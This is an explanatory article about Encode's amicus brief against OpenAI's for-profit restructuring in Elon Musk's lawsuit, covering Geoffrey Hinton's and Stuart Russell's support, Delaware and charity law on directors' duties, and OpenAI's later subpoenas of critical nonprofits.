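# Encode's amicus brief against OpenAI's for-profit conversion, and Geoffrey Hinton's support for it

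## The lawsuit, OpenAI's plan and the injunction Musk sought

On 27 December 2024 Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI safety, asked a federal court in Oakland, California, to accept a short brief opposing OpenAI's restructuring plan. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, planned to move control of its business from a nonprofit to a for-profit company. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, publicly backed the filing. The brief supported one part of Elon Musk's request for an order halting the plan while his lawsuit ran. The judge refused the order in March 2025. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

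### From charity to capped profit

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware as a charity, OpenAI, Inc., on 8 December 2015. Three days later, OpenAI (2015) introduced it as a nonprofit research company, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Musk and Sam Altman, who later became chief executive, were its co-chairs. Its certificates of incorporation limited it to charitable and educational purposes and ruled out "the private gain of any person". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted the certificates in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

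The first backers pledged $1 billion, but much less arrived as cash. In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) put the cash total at $137 million, less than a third of it from Musk, plus computing credits from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The company also wrote in that post that it had at first expected progress to come more from researchers' ideas than from supercomputers. OpenAI (2025) gave a slightly different account in a letter to California's attorney general, writing that the founders had understood from the start that they would need significant funding. Either way, by 2019 donations were not going to be enough.

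OpenAI wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. OpenAI (2019) announced that this would take billions of dollars for computing and staff, and that no existing legal form it knew of struck the right balance between raising that money and serving the mission. So it devised its own, in which investors and employees would hold stakes in a new for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, and the nonprofit's board would control the partnership. Returns were capped, at 100 times the investment for the first investors, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. TechCrunch calculated at the time that a $10 million investment would reach the cap only after returning $1 billion.

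That ceiling is so high that it would matter only if OpenAI succeeded on a scale almost no company ever has, which was the case its founders cared about. Short of that, the nonprofit's protection was its control of the partnership. Investors and employees signed papers accepting that the partnership's duty to its charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial interest at any one time, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

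### The plan of December 2024

Five years later OpenAI wanted to end this arrangement, mainly to raise more money. In 2019 it had guessed that building AGI would take about $10 billion. OpenAI pointed out that by the end of 2024, large companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI. It said investors were willing to back it but, at that scale, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

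OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. OpenAI's mission would be the stated benefit. The PBC would issue ordinary shares, and the nonprofit would exchange its existing interest for some of them at a value set by independent financial advisers. The nonprofit would hire its own leadership and staff and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI predicted that the nonprofit would become one of the best-resourced in history.

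The contentious statement, near the end of the post, was that the PBC "will run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would become much richer but no longer be in charge. *November Update*, from Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, later described the proposal as a typical PBC alongside an entirely separate philanthropic body with no explicit connection to AI safety. That seems fair, since the post assigned the nonprofit no safety work.

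OpenAI made a strong case for raising more capital but a weaker one for moving control away from the nonprofit. Investors' dislike of capped returns is a reason to lift the cap and issue normal shares, but a company can sell normal shares while one holder keeps control. OpenAI argued that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission, and that it made it hard for the nonprofit to do much besides control the business. The second argument would have done little to reassure critics who valued the nonprofit for that control.

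### Musk's suit

Musk had left OpenAI's board in February 2018. In March 2023 he started a competitor, xAI, organised as a public benefit corporation, the form OpenAI later chose.

Musk first sued OpenAI in February 2024, in a California state court in San Francisco, over what he called a betrayal of its founding aims. He dropped the case in June, a day before a scheduled hearing, without giving a reason, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against ChatGPT-maker OpenAI without explanation*. His lawyers withdrew it "without prejudice", which left him free to file again, as Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Chooses to Abandon Suit Against OpenAI, Sam Altman* (2024) explained.

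Musk sued again on 5 August, this time in federal court. In *Complaint*, Musk (2024) described the dispute as a "textbook tale of altruism versus greed" and brought fifteen claims against Altman, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and many OpenAI entities. The claims included fraud, racketeering, breach of contract and false advertising, but not antitrust violations or breach of charitable trust.

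Musk filed an amended complaint on 14 November that expanded the case to twenty-six claims. xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former member of OpenAI's board, joined as plaintiffs. The new defendants were Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner; Reid Hoffman, who had sat on the boards of both companies; Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft employee who had held a non-voting seat at OpenAI; and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. Musk wanted Bonta to join as a plaintiff and, without accusing him of wrongdoing, named him as a defendant because he had not yet replied.

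Then, on 29 November, came the motion that Encode would partly support. Musk and Zilis (2024), in *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, together with xAI, asked the judge to impose four prohibitions until the case was over:

1. No agreements that stop investors from funding OpenAI's competitors, "such as xAI". Musk alleged that OpenAI had set this condition in its October 2024 funding round, and that it amounted to a group boycott under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute.
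2. No overlapping directors between OpenAI and Microsoft, and no benefit from sensitive information that earlier overlaps had exposed. The basis was the Clayton Act, which bars one person from serving on the boards of two competitors.
3. No step towards converting OpenAI, Inc. into a for-profit enterprise, and no transfer of its material assets, including intellectual property. Here Musk relied on charitable trust law.
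4. No business between OpenAI, Inc. and any company in which a defendant had a material financial interest. This rested on California's rules against self-dealing by the directors of charities, and the plaintiffs pointed to Altman's stakes in Reddit and Stripe, among others.

Encode backed only the request to stop the conversion. The title of its brief limits its support to "the part of" the motion aimed at the restructuring, and its lawyers did not argue the antitrust claims or the allegations against Altman. The likely reason is that the ban on investor agreements would have helped xAI raise money, and an advocacy group claiming to speak for the public had nothing to gain by supporting it.

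### What Musk had to show

A preliminary injunction is a court order that forbids an act while a lawsuit is still being decided. It gives one side part of what it hopes to win before anyone has tested the evidence at trial, so judges grant it sparingly. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a Supreme Court decision of 2008, the party asking must establish four things:

- that it is likely to succeed on the merits, meaning on the legal claim itself;
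- that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- that the balance of hardship between the two sides tips in its favour;
- that an injunction would serve the public interest.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applies this test flexibly. Under its "sliding scale" approach, a plaintiff who raises only "serious questions" on the merits may still get an injunction if the balance of hardships tips sharply in the plaintiff's favor, irreparable harm is likely, and the injunction would serve the public interest.

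Suppose a donor gave a museum a painting, and the museum is about to sell it to a private collector. The donor sues and produces an old letter that may or may not oblige the museum to keep the painting on public view. Each side is equally likely to win, so a judge who required likely success would have to let the sale go ahead. Under the sliding scale, the judge could stop it, because the sale would put the painting out of reach for good, while a few months' delay would do the museum little harm and let visitors keep seeing the painting. But if the letter plainly allowed the museum to sell the painting whenever it liked, the donor would have to lose, because the judge would be forbidding something the museum has a right to do. That would be true even though the painting would be just as irreplaceable and visitors would miss it just as much.

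This is why an injunction always requires some showing on the merits. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described the "irreducible minimum" as a fair chance of success, or at least questions serious enough to need a trial. This requirement also limited how much Encode could help Musk, because Encode addressed the public interest, which could not make up for a missing legal claim, however strong that interest was.

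The claim against the conversion depended on whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, which legally binds whoever holds donated property to use it for a stated charitable purpose. A donor creates such a trust by showing an intention to do so. The attorney general normally enforces charitable trusts, but Musk and Zilis argued that a donor can too. They cited a California case about a $1 million gift to endow a chair at UCLA's medical school. The donor had specified what kind of researcher should hold the chair and sued, alleging that UCLA had ignored this condition. The appeals court treated the gift as an enforceable contract and added that the donor could also have sued if the gift had created a charitable trust.

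Nobody disputed that Musk had given more than $44 million, but he had emails rather than a comparable gift document. In the most pointed email, from September 2017, he told Altman and Brockman to go and do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop paying until they committed themselves. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

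### Encode and its filing

An amicus brief (from *amicus curiae*, "friend of the court") is a written argument that someone who is not a party to a case offers to the court. A federal trial judge may refuse it, so the outsider usually files a motion for leave, which asks permission, along with the proposed brief. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) had a seven-page brief attached. Encode's lawyers reminded Gonzalez Rogers that she had let outside groups file in an earlier case, and cited an appeals court's description of the "classic role" of such briefs as helping in cases of general public interest.

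Musk's lawyers left the public interest until the end of a 25-page argument and gave it about a page, which covered competition law, tax benefits and product safety together. Encode devoted its whole brief to the subject and argued that the public would be better off if AGI were controlled by a charity legally bound to put safety first.

Sneha Revanur founded Encode and was its president at the time. The group told the court it was a network of more than 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries, working on deepfakes, children's online safety, algorithmic weapons and more advanced AI. Its best-known work was on SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Encode co-sponsored the bill, which in California means promoting it as an outside organisation alongside the legislator who carries it. The legislature passed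 SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, three months before Encode went to court.

The Los Angeles law firm Raines Feldman Littrell filed the papers. Encode's lawyers had asked the parties beforehand whether they would consent. Musk's side agreed, OpenAI, Microsoft, Templeton and Hoffman refused, and the other parties gave no substantive answer. The refusals did not block the filing, because the decision was up to the judge.

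Press accounts often date the filing a day or two late because Encode (2024) announced in a press release dated Sunday 29 December that it had filed "today". The court's stamp on every page and the lawyers' proof of service are both dated Friday 27 December. OpenAI's post about its restructuring is also dated 27 December, though Encode's lawyers cited it as the 26th, so they worked the published plan into their brief within about a day. They could move that fast because the conversion was already public, and Musk had been asking the court to stop it since November.

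## What the brief argued, step by step

Encode's case for the injunction had four premises. First, the public has an interest in safe AI. Second, moving control to a public benefit corporation would free the people running OpenAI from a legal duty to put safety first. Third, the move would remove two particular safeguards. Fourth, no payment to the nonprofit could make up for what it gave away. Encode set out to show only that stopping the conversion serves the public interest, which follows if all four premises hold.

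### Safety as a public interest

Encode's lawyers began with the rule that the public interest becomes relevant when an injunction's effects reach beyond the parties, citing *Stormans v. Selecky*, a 2009 Ninth Circuit decision. There was little room to dispute this, since courts already consider the public interest under the *Winter* test. Encode then had the harder task of showing that OpenAI's corporate form had public consequences.

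To show that the danger was serious, Encode cited a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The choice was shrewd because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had signed the statement, so the company's lawyers could hardly call the danger fanciful. Encode added that a judge need not believe in extinction risk to care about safety, and pointed to algorithmic bias, disinformation, democratic erosion and lost jobs. These harms are easier to accept but support the argument less, because OpenAI released ChatGPT while the nonprofit was in charge, and nonprofit control did not prevent whatever ChatGPT has added to them.

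Encode also cited two polls. In late 2023 the Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 86% of voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, and that 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority.

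Polls like these can show a judge that worry about AI is widespread, but not that it is justified, and none of the figures concerns who should control an AI company. The 70% figure also comes from a question that closely follows the wording of the statement Altman signed, which is easy to agree with. Gonzalez Rogers was also strict about second-hand evidence. When Musk's side offered newspaper articles to support an antitrust claim, she treated them as hearsay and gave them little weight. Still, Encode had little need for the polls, because hardly anyone disputes that the public has a stake in safe AI.

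### Whom the directors serve

The brief's central legal argument compares two kinds of director. For directors of a charity, Encode relied on *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that those who control a charity "have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". In *Gassis v. Corkery*, a Delaware court later interpreted *Oberly* to mean that a charity's board owes duties to its beneficiaries. OpenAI had named its beneficiary in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity."

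By contrast, section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires PBC directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Encode's summary omitted the affected people, which made PBCs sound slightly more investor-focused than they are. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Encode concluded that OpenAI's duty to humanity "would evaporate".

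Encode was right about enforcement. An attorney general can sue a charity's directors on the public's behalf, and Delaware's attorney general joined the *Oberly* case to do so. Only stockholders can sue over a PBC's balancing duty, and under section 367 they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Tyler Whitmer, who signed Encode's brief, and two members of Encode's staff later signed Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The letter put OpenAI's valuation at $300 billion, so a 2% stake would cost $6 billion. The signers argued that anyone able to sue would have a strong financial reason to push the board towards profit.

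The exception is the nonprofit, which would have received a large block of PBC shares and could probably have sued. But its wealth would then have depended on the PBC's share price. The attorneys general would have kept their authority over the nonprofit's board, but Not for Private Gain pointed out in a follow-up letter that they would not have had authority over the PBC's board.

Encode overstated the contrast between the duties themselves. Just before the words that Encode quoted, the Supreme Court of Delaware wrote that courts may not "second-guess the wisdom of facially valid decisions" by the people who run a charity. Judges step in when an action poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the charity's goals or endangers its assets. In *Oberly*, the attorney general challenged a family foundation's swap of its 15% stake in the company Alleghany for American Express shares. The stake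 made up 80% of the foundation's assets, the same man chaired Alleghany and ran the foundation, and the foundation had hired no investment bank to judge the price. The court still upheld the swap, because the two sides had traded at market prices and the deal was fair.

PBC directors have plenty of room to favour safety. Section 365(b) treats a director's balancing decision as proper if it is informed and disinterested and a sensible person could approve it. In July 2026 Delaware's Court of Chancery applied that rule when it dismissed a stockholders' suit over the rescue of MPower Financing, a PBC. The directors had accepted a deal that lifted two lenders' combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, explain that directors of an ordinary company must seek the best price for stockholders when selling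 control, but that the court held PBC directors have no such duty.

A PBC board is allowed to put safety ahead of profit, but members of the public cannot force it to. A company can also write stricter rules into its certificate, as OpenAI eventually did. The California Attorney General (2025) recorded in a memorandum with the company that the PBC's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues. The December 2024 plan did not include this commitment.

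### Was safety a legal duty at all?

Encode described OpenAI's nonprofit as "legally bound to prioritize safety". It cited the Charter, OpenAI's web page about its structure, a tax return for 2022 that gave the mission as AI that "safely benefits humanity", and a 2017 registration with California's attorney general that mentioned building "safe AI technology". A charity's legal purpose comes from its certificate of incorporation, not from any of these documents. Encode never quoted the certificate, even though OpenAI (2017) had attached the original to the California registration.

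The certificate helps Encode less. The original version promised technology that "will benefit the public". The later version gives the purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and mentions safe distribution only as something the corporation may support. Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, who study nonprofit law at UCLA, quoted the later version in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025).

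Encode could have replied that an AI system that causes a catastrophe does not benefit all of humanity, so a reckless board would violate the certificate too. That seems right, but it clearly establishes only a duty to avoid disaster, not a duty to rank safety above everything else. Directors might honestly believe that releasing useful AI sooner does humanity more good, and after *Oberly* a court would be reluctant to overrule them. The signers of the open letter made a stronger argument when they started from the certificate's own words and argued that profit must come second to the purpose stated there.

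The choice of document matters because OpenAI can rewrite the mission statement on its tax form whenever it likes, but changing a charity's legal purpose is much harder. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's latest return had dropped the word "safely" from the statement. Chan Loui and Horwitz explained that changing the legal purpose involves the attorney general and typically requires approval from a court, which must first find the old purpose unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. They doubted that OpenAI could meet that standard just because investors disliked nonprofit constraints.

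### The two safeguards

Encode then named two things it expected the public to lose. The first was the commitment in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. Encode asked how a for-profit company could legally do this for a rival in its own industry.

A PBC could probably keep the commitment, given how much section 365(b) allows. Its directors could reasonably decide that a dangerous race was worse for everyone, including stockholders. The better criticism is that nothing would require them to keep the commitment, so the open letter listed its fate as "unknown".

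OpenAI's commitment to step aside for a rival was fairly loose. Encode's quotation left out the next sentence, in which OpenAI said it would settle the details in "case-by-case agreements" and gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI would have judged for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious enough and close enough to building AGI. The promise has since weakened. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further. Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of the promise, although OpenAI has left the Charter on its website.

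The other, more drastic safeguard was the board's power to cancel all equity. In October 2022 Altman drafted a reply to a complaint from Musk about OpenAI's structure and showed it to Shivon Zilis before sending it. He wrote that the capped-profit structure "also lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange on 13 December 2024, in a post meant to show that Musk had once wanted a for-profit himself. Encode quoted it against the company two weeks later.

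A text message is weak proof of a legal power, and Encode cited no contract that granted it. But Altman's description fits the papers investors signed in 2019, in which they accepted that they might lose their whole stake for the mission. Buyers of ordinary PBC shares would not normally accept such a term, so Encode was probably right that the power would disappear.

Suppose OpenAI has finished a new model, and its testers find that the model gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen. Fixing this will take six months and cost $4 billion in lost sales, and a competitor is about to launch.

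Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit's directors would ask whether releasing the model now would serve humanity. They would consider the $4 billion only to the extent that OpenAI needed it for its mission. If they judged the danger too great, they would have to wait, and investors would have little ground to complain. If the chief executive refused to wait, the directors could dismiss him and, on Altman's account, wipe out the investors' equity. If the directors released the model anyway, an attorney general could sue, but would have to convince a judge that the release was a palpable threat to the charity's purpose and not merely a bad decision.

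Under the December 2024 plan, the PBC's directors would weigh the $4 billion against the danger. Section 365(b) would protect them whether they waited six months or released the model, provided that they had informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and had not made an absurd decision. People who feared the pathogen could not sue to enforce the balancing duty.

The directors would also know that shareholders could replace them. In *Oberly* the court observed that a business corporation's directors hold their seats "at the sufferance of the shareholders". It is odd that Encode never raised this, since it may be the biggest practical difference. Under the plan, the nonprofit would have been one shareholder among several, with no guarantee that it could choose the board.

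### Could any price replace control?

Encode argued that the nonprofit's control over AGI is itself a charitable asset that "is priceless", and that the nonprofit should not sell it at any price. It drew on OpenAI's own statements. OpenAI told investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be hard to tell "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Altman had told *Wired* in 2023 that AGI would get built "exactly once". On this argument, money is poor compensation because it may lose its value, and if AGI is built only once, the nonprofit cannot sell control now and buy influence later.

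This argument works well against OpenAI, which could rebut it only by admitting that it had exaggerated, but it is weaker on its own merits. OpenAI had warned that money's role was uncertain, and Encode described this as a belief that money might cease to have value. Encode also treated control of OpenAI as control over how AGI transforms society, although the stop-and-assist commitment, which Encode had relied on a page earlier, exists because someone else might build AGI first.

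Chan Loui, whom Encode's press release listed as an expert available for comment, partly agreed with Encode. She told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that control is "pretty hard to compensate" and "not a numerical amount". But she and Horwitz explained in their Bloomberg Law article how the nonprofit could stop being the parent company. It would need to receive fair market value, including payment for the loss of control, and have a board on which most members had no financial interest in OpenAI or its partners. It would also have to monitor AI companies, including OpenAI.

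Taken literally, Encode's position would forbid that deal and every other sale, even one that left the nonprofit better able to protect the public. But Encode's closing words are narrower than its heading. Encode objects there to a sale "at any price to a for-profit enterprise with no enforceable commitment to safety", so it might accept a sale to a buyer that makes such a commitment.

Not for Private Gain made a stronger version of the argument four months later. The signers asked readers to imagine a nonprofit devoted to safe nuclear technology that sold its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. The proceeds could not buy back the same influence, even if money kept its value. The signers also pointed out that OpenAI's plan put no price on control, since the nonprofit would only exchange its existing economic interest for shares.

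A sceptic could answer that the nonprofit's control was not worth much in practice, because its board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days. Encode did not mention this. If directors cannot keep a dismissed chief executive from returning, they seem unlikely to cancel billions of dollars of equity. But Fortune (2025) reported that the episode shook investors, who told Altman that they never again wanted the nonprofit's board to be able to jeopardise their money, so they evidently thought its power was real. In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, Chan Loui, Horwitz and the tax-law scholar Ellen Aprill warned that the for-profit side could come to dominate the charity if OpenAI neglected its legal obligations, and wanted some government authority to "remain alert".

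OpenAI's objection was about capital, and a nonprofit has little to control if nobody will fund its laboratory. Musk himself had told OpenAI's leaders in December 2018 that the project "needs billions per year immediately or forget it". In a court filing quoted in the open letter, OpenAI said that recent investors had insisted on terms that would let them withhold promised money, or take money back with interest, if the company failed to simplify its structure.

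That is a serious point, but it doesn't justify as much as OpenAI needed it to. Chan Loui and Horwitz replied that OpenAI's purpose is to protect humanity, not to win the race to AGI. Issuing ordinary shares also didn't require the nonprofit to give up control. OpenAI conceded this within five months of the brief, in May 2025, when it told California's attorney general that it would still turn its business into a PBC, but under the nonprofit's control.

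### What Encode left to Musk

Encode's brief concludes in one sentence that an injunction would be in the public interest. Its lawyers did not argue that Musk was likely to win, that he had the right to sue, or that the balance of hardship favoured him. Their account of directors' duties would not have helped his claim much either, because he had to show that his own gifts had created a trust. The special duty in *Oberly* protects a charity's beneficiaries, and it exists whether or not Musk ever gave OpenAI money.

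The brief also did not address irreparable harm, where its argument about price would have fitted best. Judges considering that factor ask whether money could later repair the damage, and Encode argued on the brief's last page that no amount could.

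## Hinton's endorsement and Encode's independence from Musk

Hinton endorsed the brief in a three-sentence statement that Encode published in its press release. He did not write or sign the brief itself. Only Encode's lawyers signed it, and they never named him. They did tell the judge that "recent winners of Nobel Prizes", a group that includes Hinton, had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk.

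### An argument about keeping promises

Hinton said that OpenAI started as an "explicitly safety-focused non-profit", made safety promises in its Charter, and received "numerous tax and other benefits" as a nonprofit. He argued that letting it "tear all of that up when it becomes inconvenient" would send "a very bad message to other actors in the ecosystem".

Hinton slightly overstated the history. OpenAI's founding certificate does not mention safety, and the company published its Charter more than two years after its founding. Still, the Charter's promises were public by the time OpenAI first took investors' money in 2019.

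Hinton's point about tax is weaker than it sounds. Charities get tax relief so that their money goes to charitable ends, and OpenAI could reply that its plan would make the nonprofit richer than ever. His argument works only if the public granted these benefits for a particular purpose that a rich foundation for health care and education would not serve. Not for Private Gain later made this argument, quoting the rule that charities must use gifts "only for the purposes for which they were received in trust". Hinton did not say what benefits OpenAI received other than tax relief. The most valuable was probably trust, which helps a laboratory hire researchers who would avoid an ordinary company.

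His conclusion about other AI developers is the best part of the argument, because many of their safety commitments are voluntary. Suppose a company has promised to stop training any model that fails a certain danger test, and three years later its best model fails. The directors will ask what happened to the last company that dropped such a promise. If that company raised billions and faced no penalty, they have much less reason to stop training.

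Founders who watched a court hold OpenAI to its promises could also draw the opposite lesson and decide never to make any. Anthropic and Musk's xAI both started as PBCs, so neither began under a charity's control. The risk of discouraging such promises is a real drawback of Hinton's position, though founders who avoid them also go without the tax relief and some of the trust.

In court, Encode's lawyers focused instead on what directors would owe the public after the conversion, so if a PBC's board can protect safety as well as a charity's can, much of their case fails. Hinton's argument would still hold, because he objected to OpenAI enjoying the benefits of a promise and then dropping it. But a judge could do less with his argument, since OpenAI wrote the Charter for itself and breaking it is not automatically illegal. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, made both arguments in the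 press release, saying that the public needs a developer legally bound to put safety first and that OpenAI should "keep their word".

In the same release, Stuart Russell said the nonprofit's board was giving up "the ability to prevent OpenAI from exposing humanity to existential risk", and with it the board's reason for existing. He called it "abhorrent" that investors' profit-and-loss calculations alone should decide whether humanity survives.

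Hinton's objection depends mainly on the promises OpenAI made. If OpenAI had made none, and a charity that had bought control of it last year now wanted to sell, he would have little to complain about. Russell would still object, because the charity would lose its power to stop a dangerous release.

Russell's argument has higher stakes but relies on more assumptions. The board must really have the power he described, which Altman's quick return in 2023 put in doubt. Russell also exaggerated when he implied that only profit would count, since a PBC's directors must weigh the public benefit too. Hinton could have argued the same way, since he had recently told the BBC that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within 30 years, according to Gizmodo's *Godfather of AI Throws Support Behind Elon Musk’s Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. He instead chose an argument that someone who thinks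 the risk is zero could accept.

### Did Hinton back Musk?

Gizmodo's evidence did not fully support its headline. Gizmodo quoted Hinton on OpenAI only from the statement Encode had released, in which he mentioned neither Musk nor the lawsuit. Much of the lawsuit, including the fraud and antitrust claims, was unrelated to his argument.

The headline had some basis, though. Encode announced Hinton's support in the title of a press release about the injunction Musk was seeking. It is fair to say that Hinton supported stopping the conversion and was willing to help a filing that sided with Musk on that point.

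Four months later, on 23 April 2025, Hinton said he liked OpenAI's mission and wanted the company to carry it out "instead of enriching their investors", according to AP News' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion* (2025). He also said he was happy to see an effort "that does not involve Elon Musk". He gave no reason for this remark, but SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested it was because Musk owns a competing AI company.

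Hinton and Russell both signed the Not for Private Gain letter, along with Calvin and his colleague Sunny Gandhi of Encode, the Nobel-winning economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and ten former OpenAI employees. One of the ten, Page Hedley, told AP News that some signers supported Musk's suit while others were "understandably cynical" about it because he has a rival company.

The signers asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the nonprofit in control and to put thirteen sets of questions to OpenAI, including who would have recourse if the new company clearly harmed humanity. They also called for the nonprofit's board to have its own staff and budget, and for the removal of any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision. They wrote that blocking the plan would not be enough, because the existing safeguards had apparently not kept management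 from trying to remove those safeguards.

By signing, Hinton endorsed much more than he had in December, including the argument about directors' duties that Encode had put to the court. Not for Private Gain also contains a version of his own argument. In a footnote, the signers accepted that a commercial company might in principle build AGI responsibly. They objected that OpenAI had committed itself to a higher standard, had repeatedly benefited from being a charity, and now wanted to discard that structure under the pressure it was meant to resist.

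They also answered the claim that humanity would be better off if OpenAI reached AGI first, partly by listing the company's broken or doubtful commitments. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to the team responsible for AGI's safety and then, they wrote, broken that promise. It had also pressed departing employees into agreements not to criticise the company. If the aim was to beat China, they added, OpenAI could give its staff and computers to another American developer. This suggestion is consistent with the Charter, but it is hard to imagine any large company accepting it.

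Hinton continued to question OpenAI's plans after the company announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. In August he and Russell signed another open letter, with seven questions for the company. According to Encode (2025), these included whether OpenAI still had a legal duty to put its mission first and what would happen to the caps on investors' profits. Not for Private Gain organised the letter with the Midas Project, a watchdog, and a coalition of California nonprofits.

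Hinton seems to have made no public comment on the trial in 2026. Russell testified for Musk as his only expert witness on AI technology, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026).

### The subpoenas

OpenAI suspected that its critics were serving a competitor. It had some reason to be wary of Musk, who had offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI in February 2025. In a filing described in NDTV's *Musk's lawyers ask US judge to block OpenAI*, OpenAI alleged that he had also tried to bring Meta's Mark Zuckerberg into the bid, though Zuckerberg did not join. OpenAI tended to treat other critics as part of the same campaign. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* criticises the company for conflating their interests with Musk's in its letter to the attorney general.

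Encode had tried to head off this charge. Its lawyers declared in the brief that no party's lawyer had written any of it, and that nobody except Encode or its lawyers had given money intended to pay for it. Federal appeals courts require such a declaration, and lawyers risk punishment for lying to a judge, so it deserves some weight. But it covers only this brief, so Encode would not have had to disclose a donor who paid its general running costs.

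In August 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas on Encode and Calvin. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the list of nine requests. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces it in full.

Five of the requests concerned contact with named people and groups. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk had helped found Encode, given it money or had a hand in the August open letter. It also asked about coordination and communications with Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute, an AI-safety nonprofit. The other four went further:

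- the name of every funder of Encode, with amounts and dates;
- everything about OpenAI's governance or any change to it;
- everything about SB 53, a California bill requiring safety disclosures from large AI developers, which Encode was then campaigning for;
- everything about Musk's offer or any other bid for OpenAI.

Because the group had campaigned against the restructuring, the request about governance covered almost all of its work on the subject, including private conversations with former OpenAI employees.

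Calvin waited until the governor had signed SB 53 to tell his story, on 10 October. He wrote that OpenAI had "used the pretext of their lawsuit against Elon Musk to intimidate their critics". He said that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to anyone there. Encode had three full-time employees at the time, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). Encode refused to hand over any documents, and Calvin told Goldman that OpenAI never responded.

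Kwon replied the same day that Encode had been among the first outsiders to file in support of Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding. He wrote that a safety group siding with Musk "raises legitimate questions about what is going on". He called subpoenas a routine step and said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. In a later post, he said lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate a narrower set.

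OpenAI was entitled to seek relevant evidence about Musk from outsiders because it had counterclaimed that he was harassing the company. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and then helped with the Not for Private Gain letter, accepted this but objected that such requests must be narrow and have some basis. He pointed out that nonprofits often file amicus briefs and that companies very rarely subpoena them for it. He added that Delaware's attorney general had also filed one in the same case.

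According to Calvin, Encode objected and OpenAI went silent, so the negotiation Kwon described did not take place. This makes Kwon's defence of the wording less convincing. Encode's filing of the amicus brief also doesn't explain why OpenAI subpoenaed other nonprofits. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits received subpoenas. Page knew of three besides Encode, all of which had campaigned against the restructuring but had not filed a brief in the case. Tyler Whitmer, who signed Encode's brief, had signed the April letter with one of the three, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

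James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how Musk's funding of nonprofits would matter to the lawsuit. He thought such demands might suit a fight between two huge companies but were oppressive for small groups, which must pay lawyers whether they comply or resist. Encode found lawyers who worked for free. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also objected publicly. He agreed that Musk was "out to get us", but wrote that the company must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

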